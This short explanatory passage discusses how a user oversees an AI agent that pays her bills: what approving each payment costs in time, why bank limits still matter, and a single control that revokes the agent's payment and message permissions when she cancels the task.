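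A user might prefer to approve every payment, which is a good choice for one monthly bill. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds with the best screen. At that speed, 12 approvals a year would take less than seven minutes, but approving 600 replies a month would take about five and a half hours. The limits at the bank are still worth having, because by the tenth bill she may well be approving without looking.

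In September, she moves to another supplier and cancels the task. One button should stop the daily check and revoke the agent's permissions to make payments and read the company's messages, because she is unlikely to remember that she granted them separately. The old supplier's final bill may arrive two weeks later, when the agent can no longer pay it. She can pay it herself or have the permission end in October instead.
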